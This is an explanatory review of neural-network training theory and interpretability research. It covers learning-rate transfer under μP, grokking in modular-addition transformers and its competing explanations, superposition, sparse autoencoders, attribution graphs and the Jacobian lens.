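Language models complicate this further because their training usually adapts the step size for each weight. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 training runs, with models of 43 million to 787 million parameters. At each checkpoint they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation and simulated training at various learning rates. At many checkpoints the simulation was stable at the learning rate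 in use but diverged at a slightly higher one, which meant the model was at the edge of stability. Models left the edge when the learning rate became small enough late in training, or when the batches were too small.

Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, disagree about small batches. They trained a model with 150 million parameters and varied the batch size and learning rate in their simulations. They conclude that training happens at the edge for all batch sizes, but that random noise sets the limit for small batches and curvature sets it for large ones. The two groups use different quadratic approximations and tests, which may account for some of the disagreement.

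Meterez and colleagues also found that a local quadratic approximation describes the end of training much better than the beginning. From a checkpoint 90% of the way through training, it predicted the fall in loss to within 10% for nearly all of the remaining run. From the halfway point, it worked for at most 2% of total training, and from early checkpoints it failed almost immediately.

### Setting the learning rate on a small model

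Training diverges if the learning rate is too high and wastes computing power if it is too low. Trying many rates on a large model takes too much computation, so developers would like to tune a small model and copy its settings to the large one. This fails when networks are set up in the usual way, because the best learning rate changes with the network's width.

*Tensor Programs V*, by Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), explains the problem with a network that has one input, n hidden units and one output. Its input weights form a list U and its output weights a list V, so for input x the output is (V·U)x, where V·U is the sum of the products of matching entries. In the standard setup, each entry of U has a typical size of 1 and each entry of V a typical size of 1/√n. One training step at learning rate 1 adds gU to V and gV to U, where g is a number that depends on the example and the loss.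 The factor in front of x becomes

V·U + gU·U + gV·V + g²U·V.

U·U is a sum of n squares that average 1, so it is about n. A single step changes the output by roughly g(n + 1), which is about 101g for 100 hidden units and 10,001g for 10,000. A wider network therefore needs a lower learning rate to keep training from diverging.

Lowering the rate for the whole network creates another problem. At a rate of 1/n, the change to V moves the output by about g, but the change to U moves it by only g/n, so the first layer of a very wide network would hardly learn anything.

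Maximal update parametrisation, or μP, gives each layer its own scaling. In this example, the entries of V start at size 1/n, the learning rate for V is 1/n and the rate for U is n. The two main terms then become (g/n)U·U ≈ g and gnV·V ≈ g, so both layers contribute equally and the output changes by about 2g at any width. μP applies the same principle to real networks, with separate rules for input, hidden and output weights.

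Yang and colleagues found that the best learning rate for a simple image classifier shifted by about a factor of ten between widths 256 and 8,192 under the standard setup, but stayed about the same under μP. They then used μP to tune a proxy model with 40 million parameters and copied its settings to a language model with 6.7 billion parameters, based on GPT-3. The tuning used 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model. The large model performed better than the published 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 and was comparable to the version with 13 billion.

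That comparison was not entirely fair. The team also retrained the original model and got a loss of 2.03, against 1.98 with the copied settings, but the retrained model used an older attention design by mistake and less precise arithmetic. In a second test that did not rely on that baseline, settings tuned on a 13-million-parameter model lowered the loss of the 350-million-parameter BERT-large from 1.731 to 1.683, whereas copying the settings without μP made training diverge.

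### Why a small model is enough

For μP to work, the proxy must be large enough that its best learning rate is nearly the same as the full model's, though it still performs much worse. The best learning rate must therefore settle at a smaller width than the loss does. Yang and colleagues could not explain why, but they described the best learning rate as a "macroscopic" variable and the network's function as a "microscopic" detail.

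*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP (2025)* proves that, for deep linear networks, the best learning rate approaches a fixed value above zero as width grows. This convergence would not help with tuning if it were too slow.

Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, work out how quickly the best learning rate must settle as width grows for tuning on a small model to be worthwhile. Near the best rate the loss curve is roughly a parabola, so an error of b in the rate raises the loss by an amount about proportional to b². Suppose the loss gap between width n and infinite width shrinks as n^−α, and the error in the best rate shrinks as n^−β. The extra loss from using the small model's rate then shrinks as n^−2β. Tuning a small model is more efficient than tuning the large one directly if 2β > α.

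This condition can fail even under μP. Ghosh and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer to decide whether a point in 64-dimensional space lies inside or outside a ball. The best learning rate kept changing as width increased, and tuning small networks appeared to bring no advantage. So the method's success with language models depends on something about the data, the architecture or the training, as well as on μP.

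In a small Llama-style transformer, the best learning rate at width 128 was still almost ideal at width 2,048. One explanation is that a few directions in each layer account for most of the fall in loss. Researchers separated the 60 most important directions in each layer from the rest. The loss reduction from those 60 was nearly the same at every width, while the rest contributed more in wider models. The important directions largely determine the best learning rate, and the others improve the loss without shifting that rate much.

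When they trained the same model with Muon, a newer training method that spreads the improvement over many more directions, the best learning rate drifted more and copying it worked less well. This fits the explanation, although the evidence is qualitative. In practice, developers also train larger models for longer, and *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons (2026)* identifies longer training as a major challenge for copying learning rates.

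### Do different networks learn similar representations?

A theory of training would be more useful if networks with different designs ended up alike. Simon and colleagues collect evidence that they often do. Image generators with quite different architectures produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. Researchers have also found similar representations (patterns of activations) in networks that differ in initial weights, width, training data and objective. Huh and colleagues reported in 2024 that as language models improve, their representations become more like those of vision models. One proposed explanation is that these networks learn the same structure in the world that produced their data.

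Neuron 12 in one network has no particular relation to neuron 12 in another, so researchers compare representations by looking at how each network arranges the same set of items. Different measures of this can give different results. Suppose two networks both place "cat" next to "dog", "car" next to "bus" and "apple" next to "pear", but one puts the animals closer to the vehicles than to the fruit, and the other does the reverse. A measure based only on each word's nearest neighbour would give a perfect match, while one based on all the distances would not.

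Simon and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues, which found that the apparent convergence of different networks' representations depends crucially on how researchers measure similarity. A claim that networks learn "the same" representation is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the measure. Simon and colleagues list the choice of measure and the range of networks that converge among their open problems.

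### What learning mechanics leaves out

Simon and colleagues expect the theory to fail for many small, hand-built or otherwise unusual networks, and they accept this in exchange for a simple account of large ones. They warn that most macroscopic statistics follow no simple law, so researchers must search for the few that do. The models they can solve exactly are mostly linear in either the data or the weights. Some special cases are nonlinear in both, but there is no general theory of them yet, let alone one for a whole language model. For now, they hope to understand separate pieces, such as how to set a learning rate.

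They also concede a more basic limit, which is that the theory cannot explain on its own what a network's activations mean. Nobody can write an equation for "dog" in terms of pixels, which is why people train networks to recognise dogs. For example, the sharpness of an image classifier can show whether its training is near the edge of stability, but not which neurons respond to fur.

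## What does each kind of explanation say about one small network?

Some networks trained on arithmetic first memorise their training examples, keep getting other examples wrong for thousands of steps, and then learn the general rule fairly suddenly. Power and colleagues reported this in 2022 and named it grokking. Researchers have since explained it locally, by examining the parts of a trained network, and globally, in terms of quantities such as the total size of the weights.

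### A network that adds modulo 113

In modular addition, numbers wrap around when they reach a fixed size. Clocks work modulo 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a transformer to add modulo 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). The transformer takes two numbers, a and b, and an equals sign as input, and gives a score to each of the 113 possible answers. It has roughly 227,000 parameters, with one attention layer of four heads, one MLP layer of 512 neurons and a residual stream 128 numbers wide.

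There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. Each training step used all the training sums. Training also included weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every step regardless of the data, here by multiplying each one by 0.999.

Training accuracy soon reached 100%. Accuracy on the other sums stayed low until about step 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100%.

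### How the trained network adds

The network adds by rotating around a circle. Its computation has three stages:

1. The embedding turns each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k is the frequency. The network does this for several frequencies at once.
2. The attention and MLP layers multiply these values together to get the point for a + b:
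 cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),
 sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. The output matrices compare that point with the point for each possible answer c, which gives the score cos(w(a + b − c)), and add up the scores from all the frequencies.

A cosine is largest, at 1, when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns. That happens when c equals a + b modulo 113, so the network doesn't need a separate step to wrap the sum around.

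The same method works by hand for 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the answer is 2. With k = 1, neighbouring numbers are 51.4° apart on the circle. The number 5 sits at (−0.223, −0.975) and 4 sits at (−0.901, −0.434). The formulas in stage 2 give a cosine of 0.201 − 0.423 ≈ −0.223 and a sine of 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975, which is exactly where 2 sits. The scores are then:

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | Average |
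|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.56 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.20 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.20 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.56 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.14 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.14 |

With one frequency, the right answer already scores highest, but the wrong answer 3 scores 0.62. Averaging in a second frequency lowers that to 0.20, because the two waves peak together only at the right answer.

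Modulo 113, the extra frequencies matter much more. With any single frequency, some wrong answer scores 0.998, and a little noise could push it above the right answer. The trained network uses five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they had equal weight, the highest-scoring wrong answer would average about 0.52. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) prove that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained closely matched this growth.

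### The evidence for this algorithm

Nanda and colleagues started with the weights. Using a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves, they found that the embedding consists almost entirely of six of the 56 possible frequencies. The later parts of the network use only five of those. The matrix from the neurons to the scores consists almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder has less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm, a measure of its overall magnitude.

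The neurons' activations also fit the formula in stage 2. Along the direction that should carry the cosine for k = 14, they came to about 44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb), which is very nearly a multiple of that formula. Over the ten directions, the predicted formula explained between 93% and 98% of the variance. Five cosine terms explained 95% of the variance in the 1.4 million scores, of which there are 113 for each sum.

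The ablations are more convincing evidence than the periodic activations, which could still be a by-product of some other method. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, which suggests that the remaining components only made the predictions worse. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' activations instead raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

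The account is incomplete at the level of individual neurons. A formula with a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance in 433 of the 512 neurons. Replacing those neurons' activations with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%, but the other 79 kept their original activations in that test.

The local account is this simple only in the right coordinates. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examines a one-layer transformer that multiplies modulo 113. Multiplication becomes addition of exponents if each number is written as a power of a fixed base. For example, modulo 7, 3⁵ is 5 and 3⁴ is 4, so 5 × 4 is 3⁹, which is 6. A version of the Fourier transform suited to these exponents shows the same few clean frequencies as in addition. Earlier analyses had found many frequencies in networks trained on multiplication, which seemed to indicate a messier method. Someone using only the ordinary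 transform would have wrongly concluded that the network had no tidy algorithm.

### The algorithm forms before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they used two measurements to look for it earlier in training. For the restricted loss, they kept only the five frequencies in the scores to measure how well the unfinished algorithm worked by itself. For the excluded loss, they removed those five frequencies and tested the network on its training sums to measure how well it could do by memory alone.

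| Steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | The network memorised its training sums. The excluded loss fell along with the training loss, and the restricted loss stayed high. |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The restricted loss started to fall and the excluded loss rose, although training and test loss barely moved. |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The weights shrank sharply, the remains of memorisation disappeared, and the test loss suddenly dropped. |

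So the network had mostly learned to add long before its test accuracy rose. Accuracy jumped when weight decay removed the memorised answers that had been outweighing the algorithm's. A graph of test accuracy doesn't show the 8,000 steps of progress before the jump.

This explains what happened during the delay but not why the delay lasted about 10,000 steps. Nanda and colleagues concede that their measurements can't predict when the jump will come. The measurements also depend on knowing which five frequencies the network will end up with, which the researchers learned by analyzing the finished network.

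### Weight decay and the cost of memorising

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains the delay as a competition between two circuits in the network, one that memorises and one that generalises. Although it mentions circuits, the explanation is effectively global because it depends only on how fast each circuit develops and how much weight each one takes.

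Larger scores for the right answers lower the training loss, but they require larger weights, which weight decay opposes. A circuit is efficient if it produces large scores from small weights. The memorising circuit forms quickly and fits the training data, while the generalising circuit forms slowly but is more efficient, so training gradually strengthens the generalising circuit and weakens the memorising one. In a toy simulation that changed one condition at a time, the test loss fell without delay when the two circuits developed at the same speed, and it never fell when the generalising circuit was less efficient.

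The most useful part of the theory is that a memorising circuit needs more weight for every extra training example, while a circuit that adds needs the same weight however many there are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that memorising needs one unit of weight per example and adding needs 1,400 units in total. Memorising then needs less weight than adding only when there are fewer than 1,400 examples. Stronger weight decay raises the penalty on both circuits in the same proportion, so the crossover stays at 1,400.

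That led to a prediction nobody had tested, that a network that has already learned to add should go back to memorising if training continues on a set smaller than the critical size. Varma and colleagues tried this with addition modulo 113 and called the result "ungrokking". Test accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero over a narrow range of dataset sizes, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. They also trained 200 new networks on 1,500 to 2,050 sums, a little above their estimate of the critical size. At least six ended with intermediate test accuracy, including one at 83%.

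The trigonometry gives no reason to expect any of this. It describes how the network adds, and a network that can add doesn't obviously need its old examples. On the other hand, the theory of efficiency would be the same if the network added by some entirely different method. (The experiments did borrow from the local account. To measure the efficiency of generalising circuits alone, the researchers selected networks in which over 95% of the scores' size came from the trigonometric components.)

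The paper acknowledges that its theory needs weight decay, although grokking sometimes happens without it. It suggests that gradient descent itself may favour efficient circuits in some weaker way. It also doesn't explain why generalising circuits form more slowly.

### Grokking without weight decay

*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) describes a case that the efficiency theory can't explain. A small network with 100 hidden neurons was trained to add modulo 23, using plain gradient descent and no weight decay. It still grokked, and its weights grew throughout training.

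One explanation for the delay in generalisation is that training moves from lazy to rich. At first the network fits the training data by recombining the random features it started with. For a task like modular addition, those features are nearly useless on new examples. Later the features adapt to the task, and the network generalises.

To test this, they multiplied the network's output by a constant, α. With a large α, tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the data, so the features hardly change at first. With a small α, the weights have to move much further, and the features adapt early. Lowering α shortened the delay and eventually eliminated it. This also worked on the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, where grokking was barely visible at α = 0.15. Neither the list of frequencies nor the efficiency theory would have suggested this experiment.

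Kumar and colleagues also built a network whose output, however many neurons it has, depends on only two summaries of its weights: the average weight vector and the average products of pairs of weights. The target was the square of a weighted sum of the inputs. Early in training, the network approximated this target with a linear function of the inputs, which raised its test loss. The loss fell once the average products lined up with the target. The two summaries are macroscopic variables of the kind that researchers in learning mechanics look for, and here they account for the whole test-loss curve.

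The delay also depends on how well the initial features suit the task. In an experiment on random data, the researchers chose training labels that matched the network's initial features well, moderately or badly. With a good match the network generalised at once, with a moderate match it grokked, and with a bad match it never generalised. The theory doesn't give a numerical value for the delay, and *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) points out that it also doesn't explain why some networks find the structure quickly and others take so long.

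### Predicting the length of the delay

Work since 2025 has brought the two theories closer together. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes two phases of training, in which the network quickly reaches the lazy solution and then drifts slowly towards smaller weights while still fitting the training data. In the linear models of *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026), some changes to the weights alter predictions on new data but not on the training data. Training on that data therefore can't reverse these changes, and only weight decay does. At the settings of Nanda and colleagues, weight decay alone halves a weight about every 690 steps. With a tenth of the weight decay, halving would take about 6,900 steps.

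The delay should therefore be roughly inversely proportional to the weight decay. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) tests this for addition modulo 97, with ten runs at each setting:

| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Average steps to grok |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | – |
| 0.1 | 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 3,150 |
| 1 | 10 | 2,100 |
| 2 | 3 | 43,667 |
| 5 | 0 | – |

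The prediction is roughly right in the middle of the table, where raising weight decay tenfold, from 0.1 to 1, made grokking six times faster. After a correction for how far the weights had to shrink, the delay should have matched the law exactly, but it was still off by about a third. The law fails outside this range. No run grokked at 0.01, and at 2 and 5 the weight decay was so strong that most or all of the runs failed.

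These runs show that weight decay affects the delay, but they don't show that it does so through the size of the weights. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*. Without intervention, networks grokked at nearly the same norm (the total size of their weights) each time. The researchers then rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen level. The networks grokked at every level chosen, but the delay grew exponentially with the norm. By their formula, holding the norm 10% higher roughly doubles the delay. Rescaling the weights only once made little difference, because the norm drifted back.

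So these networks can grok without small weights, but large weights slow grokking down. This result may not carry over to language models, which normally include a layer that rescales activations. Adding such a layer changed the effect, because the size of the weights then no longer determines the size of the output. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied did not have this layer.

Weight decay still can't fully explain delayed generalisation. In the model of *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026), the delay persists without it, and regularisation (weight decay or something similar) only changes the length of the delay or determines whether the network reaches a given accuracy. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports that networks that had grokked lost their ability to generalise after about ten million steps without weight decay, although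 the training set hadn't changed. The efficiency theory predicts this loss only when the training set shrinks.

The lazy-to-rich theory has also needed adjusting. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) finds that the features improve slowly from the start, with no abrupt switch from lazy to rich training. The output layer, however, stays biased towards the training examples until the features are good enough. This fits the gradual progress Nanda and colleagues measured. It seems most likely that grokking needs only a fast way to fit the training data and a slow way to generalise, and that in many networks weight decay sets the speed of the slow one.

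### The clock and the pizza

None of these global theories depends on how the network adds, and networks may do it in more than one way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two one-layer transformers that had learned to add modulo 59. Both placed the numbers on circles. One had ordinary attention and used the method described above, which the researchers call the clock. They fixed the other network's attention to give every token the same weight. This network could not use attention to multiply, and it learned another method, the pizza.

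The pizza network takes the average of the points for a and b, which lies inside the circle, at half the angle of a + b. It then has to double that angle. It can do so with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for any t, and two ReLU neurons are enough to compute an absolute value. The resulting score for an answer c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The first factor is the distance of the average from the centre of the circle, and the second is the clock's score. If a and b are nearly opposite each other, their average lies near the centre, where its angle is hard to read.

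Modulo 7 with k = 1, the clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3. The pizza gives it 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 6 + 3. A second frequency makes up for this because, with k = 2, the numbers 6 and 3 are close together on the circle, and the pizza's score for 6 + 3 rises to 0.90.

Accuracy could not tell the two networks apart, so Zhong and colleagues used other tests:

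| Test | Pizza network | Clock network |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance: near 0 if the right answer's score depends on a − b, near 1 if it doesn't | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Gradient symmetry: 100% if changing a's embedding affects a score exactly as changing b's does | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Accuracy with only three circles left in the embedding | 91.4% | 100% |

With only one circle left, the pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed at particular values of a − b, as the pizza formula predicts. That formula also explained about 99% of the variance in the network's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

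The researchers also trained many networks with attention partway between fixed and ordinary. As attention got closer to ordinary, the networks tended to switch from the pizza to the clock, with a fairly sharp boundary that moved as the networks got wider. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers they trained arranged the numbers in circles. The others used lines and more complicated curves, and nobody has fully worked out how those networks add.

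This is the best-known evidence that a network's behaviour doesn't determine its mechanism, and researchers often cite it as a reason to examine a network's parts. It is slightly weaker than it sounds, because the two networks give the same answers but different scores. The first test in the table uses only scores, so someone who could see every score but none of the weights would have a good chance of telling the networks apart. That would be impossible for the two networks that compute |x|, because their outputs are identical.

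### Are the clock and the pizza really different?

McCracken and colleagues argue that both are versions of one abstract algorithm. Each group of neurons with the same frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the right answer is the one that all the groups have in common. The Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result in number theory, works in a similar way. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. McCracken and colleagues accept that the underlying circuits may differ a good deal, just as two programs can search a road network in the same order but store the list of places differently.

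Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, saying that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues describe it, does not arise in practice. They looked at the inputs to the first layer of neurons, before the ReLU, in hundreds of trained networks. With fixed or ordinary attention, the values for all possible sums formed nearly the same flat disc, the shape made by adding the two points, as the pizza does. They found it even in the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. If they are right, the local account of the original transformer also needs correcting, because the first neurons would receive sums of waves in a and b, and the products would appear only after the ReLU.

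When the researchers instead gave a network the two embeddings side by side, with no attention layer to combine them, the values formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. They count the torus and the disc as the same family of shapes, because flattening the torus in the right way gives the disc. Whether the networks also share a mechanism depends on how much detail the word "mechanism" is meant to cover. They follow the same abstract algorithm, but individual neurons in the torus network receive different inputs.

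Networks whose algorithms are known in advance provide cleaner evidence. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six algorithms that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two count duplicates. They built each algorithm into a transformer and made 100 variants of it, for a total of 600 networks, all at least 96% accurate.

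They then compared the networks' internal activations without using any description of the algorithms. On a scale where 1 means two groups of networks are indistinguishable, groups with the same algorithm scored high. The sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another and only 0.01 with the counting ones. Equally accurate networks can therefore work in quite different ways. Because people designed these algorithms, though, the experiment can't show how often training produces such differences.

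## Which parts of a language model can be explained one at a time?

Nanda and colleagues found the circles in their transformer partly because they knew what the network was for. A language model does many things, and nobody has a list of the algorithms inside it, so researchers look for units that they can explain one at a time and then connect. Neurons are the obvious candidates. Most of the field abandoned them in the early 2020s for units that a second network learns, but in late 2026 several groups argued for returning to neurons.

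### How a modern neuron works

The neurons described so far compute one weighted sum and apply ReLU to it. Most current language models use a design called SwiGLU, in which each neuron computes two weighted sums and multiplies them:

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x), where SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^−z).

Here x is the residual stream at one token (after rescaling), g and u are the neuron's two lists of incoming weights, and a is its activation. SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The first sum, g·x, works as a gate. When it is well below zero, SiLU(g·x) is close to zero, and the neuron does very little whatever the second sum, u·x, is.

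| Gate sum g·x | Second sum u·x | Activation a |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.72 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.72 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.28 |
| −3 | −2 | 0.28 |

The neuron then adds a × w to the residual stream, where a is its activation and w is its fixed list of outgoing weights, so it can only push the stream forwards or backwards along one line. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore describe a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. A steering vector is one that researchers add to a model's activations to push its behaviour in some direction. The positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation are called its poles. Researchers often examine them separately, because the texts that make a neuron strongly positive may have little in common with those that make it strongly negative.

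Llama-3.1-8B, which several of these studies use, has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in total. They all write to a residual stream with only 4,096 dimensions.

### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The first problem was that many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

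The superposition hypothesis is that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. The networks kept only the two most important features when all five were usually present, but kept all five when each was rare.

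A regular pentagon shows how two numbers can represent five features. Each feature has its own arrow of length 1 from the centre to a corner, and any combination of features is stored as the sum of their arrows. Taking the dot product of the stored pair of numbers with a feature's arrow, subtracting 0.31 and applying ReLU recovers that feature.

- If one feature is present, its own reading is 1 − 0.31 = 0.69. Its neighbours' dot products are about 0.31, and those of the other two are −0.81, so all four readings are zero.
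- If two features that are not neighbours are present, each has a dot product of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, and both readings are zero. The absent feature between them gets a reading of 0.31.

In the second case, both real features disappear and a false one appears. If each feature is present in 1% of inputs, two or more coincide in only about one input in a thousand, so the errors are rare enough to accept in exchange for three extra features. If each is present in half of inputs, two or more coincide 81% of the time and the scheme is useless. Superposition therefore works only for sparse features, which are usually absent.

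If each neuron in a network took part in several unrelated features that rarely occur together, explaining neurons one by one would be hopeless. Early audits seemed to confirm this. In Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), which studied a small one-layer language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. An OpenAI project the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

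These scores showed that neurons were hard to read with the tools of 2023, but not why. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three other possible causes, one of which can occur with only two neurons. Suppose feature A raises both neurons' activations, and feature B raises the first and lowers the second. Both neurons respond to both features, even though there are only two features and their directions are at right angles. Rotating the axes by 45° would put one feature on each axis.

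### Learning a new set of units

If neurons are the wrong units, a second network can try to learn better ones. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a vector of activations x and computes a much longer list of feature activations f, from which it rebuilds the original:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + c) and x̂ = W_dec f + b.

Training adjusts the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the constants b and c to reduce

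‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalises the use of many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Each column of the resulting dictionary, W_dec, is a direction, and any one activation vector uses only a few of these directions. *Towards Monosemanticity* used this method to decompose a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, many of them much easier to describe than the neurons.

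An SAE describes the activations at one point in the model but not how the model computes the next ones. A transcoder also uses many sparse features, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so it can replace the layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can also contribute to the outputs of all later MLP layers.

### From Dallas to Austin

Attribution graphs show how learned features lead to an answer on one prompt. Researchers build them as follows:

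1. They run the prompt through the original model and record its attention patterns.
2. They replace the MLP layers with transcoder features. At each point they add an error term equal to whatever the transcoder gets wrong, so that the final output still matches the original exactly.
3. They hold the attention patterns and the rescaling factors fixed, which makes each feature's effect on the next ones linear.
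4. They calculate each connection as the activation of the earlier feature times its effect per unit on the later one.
5. They discard features and connections that hardly affect the answer, and group similar features by hand.

Lindsey and colleagues published the best-known example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". In the graph, features for "Dallas" and "state" activate features for Texas, while features for "capital" activate others that make the model likely to name a capital. Both sets then activate features that promote the word "Austin". The "Dallas" features also promote "Austin" directly, but more weakly, so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a memorised association.

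Invented numbers show how step 4 works. If the Texas group has an activation of 4 and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to "say Austin", the group contributes 2. If "say a capital" contributes 3 and the shortcut from Dallas contributes 0.5, the total is 5.5. The graph then predicts that removing the Texas group would leave 3.5.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by intervening on the original model. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model answered "Texas". When they replaced the Texas features with California features from another prompt, it answered "Sacramento". These results are good evidence that the graph describes causes inside the model and not just correlations. The graph still explains only one prediction, and a different question about Dallas would need another graph.

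### The gap between the replacement and the original

Learned features only approximate the model. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) pointed out that inserting one of the best SAEs then available at a single layer made a language model predict text only about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a circuit requires replacements at many layers, which could make the predictions even worse.

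The drop is easy to overlook because the loss itself changes little. Chinchilla's predicted loss was about 1.97. The best model with a tenth of the compute would have a loss of about 2.05, and the best with a hundredth would have a loss of about 2.17, only 10% higher than Chinchilla's.

The error terms in an attribution graph hide how much of the model's computation the features leave unexplained, because they restore the model's exact output regardless of how much that is. Learned features can also be poor units of explanation. In a larger dictionary, one broad feature may split into several narrow ones, and a general feature may fail to activate on some inputs because a more specific feature has taken over its role there.

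### Turning a layer's contents into words

Another approach, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, leaves the model unchanged and estimates which words an activation tends to make it say, immediately or later in the text. Anthropic researchers introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

Take the residual stream h at some layer and token. A small nudge to h changes the final residual stream at that token and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of these effects, with one entry for each pair of numbers in the two streams. The researchers average it over many positions in a thousand prompts to get a single matrix J for each layer, and then calculate

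scores = softmax(W_U norm(Jh)),

where norm is the model's usual rescaling, W_U is the final matrix that turns the stream into a score for each token, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens are the readout.

Averaging separates an activation's usual effect from its effect in one particular context. Suppose a nudge raises the score of "nine" by 2 on each of two prompts, but raises the score of "wall" by 3 on the first and lowers it by 3 on the second. On average, it adds 2 to "nine" and nothing to "wall". An older method, the logit lens, skips J and applies the final matrix directly to h. This works well in late layers but poorly in early ones, where the model represents things differently.

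In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the readout went from "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers to "nine" and then "seven". In the last layers, it switched to the next piece of "crookedly". None of the arithmetic appeared in the model's written output.

The researchers also changed the model's representations. When the model had chosen soccer as its sport, they replaced the soccer direction with the rugby direction, and it answered "Rugby". In a more demanding test, they split the model's representation of various concepts into a part that the lens vectors could reconstruct and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. Replacing it with the corresponding part for another concept put that concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of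 trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the remainder.

The lens finds a small part of the activations that strongly affects what the model can express in words. It never reconstructed more than 10% of the variance at any layer, and readouts from roughly the first third of the model were mostly noise. Unless researchers extend it, it works only for concepts that correspond to a single token. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, an outside assessment that Anthropic requested, describes the lens as likely to be useful but limited, with uses such as suggesting hypotheses about strange behaviour.

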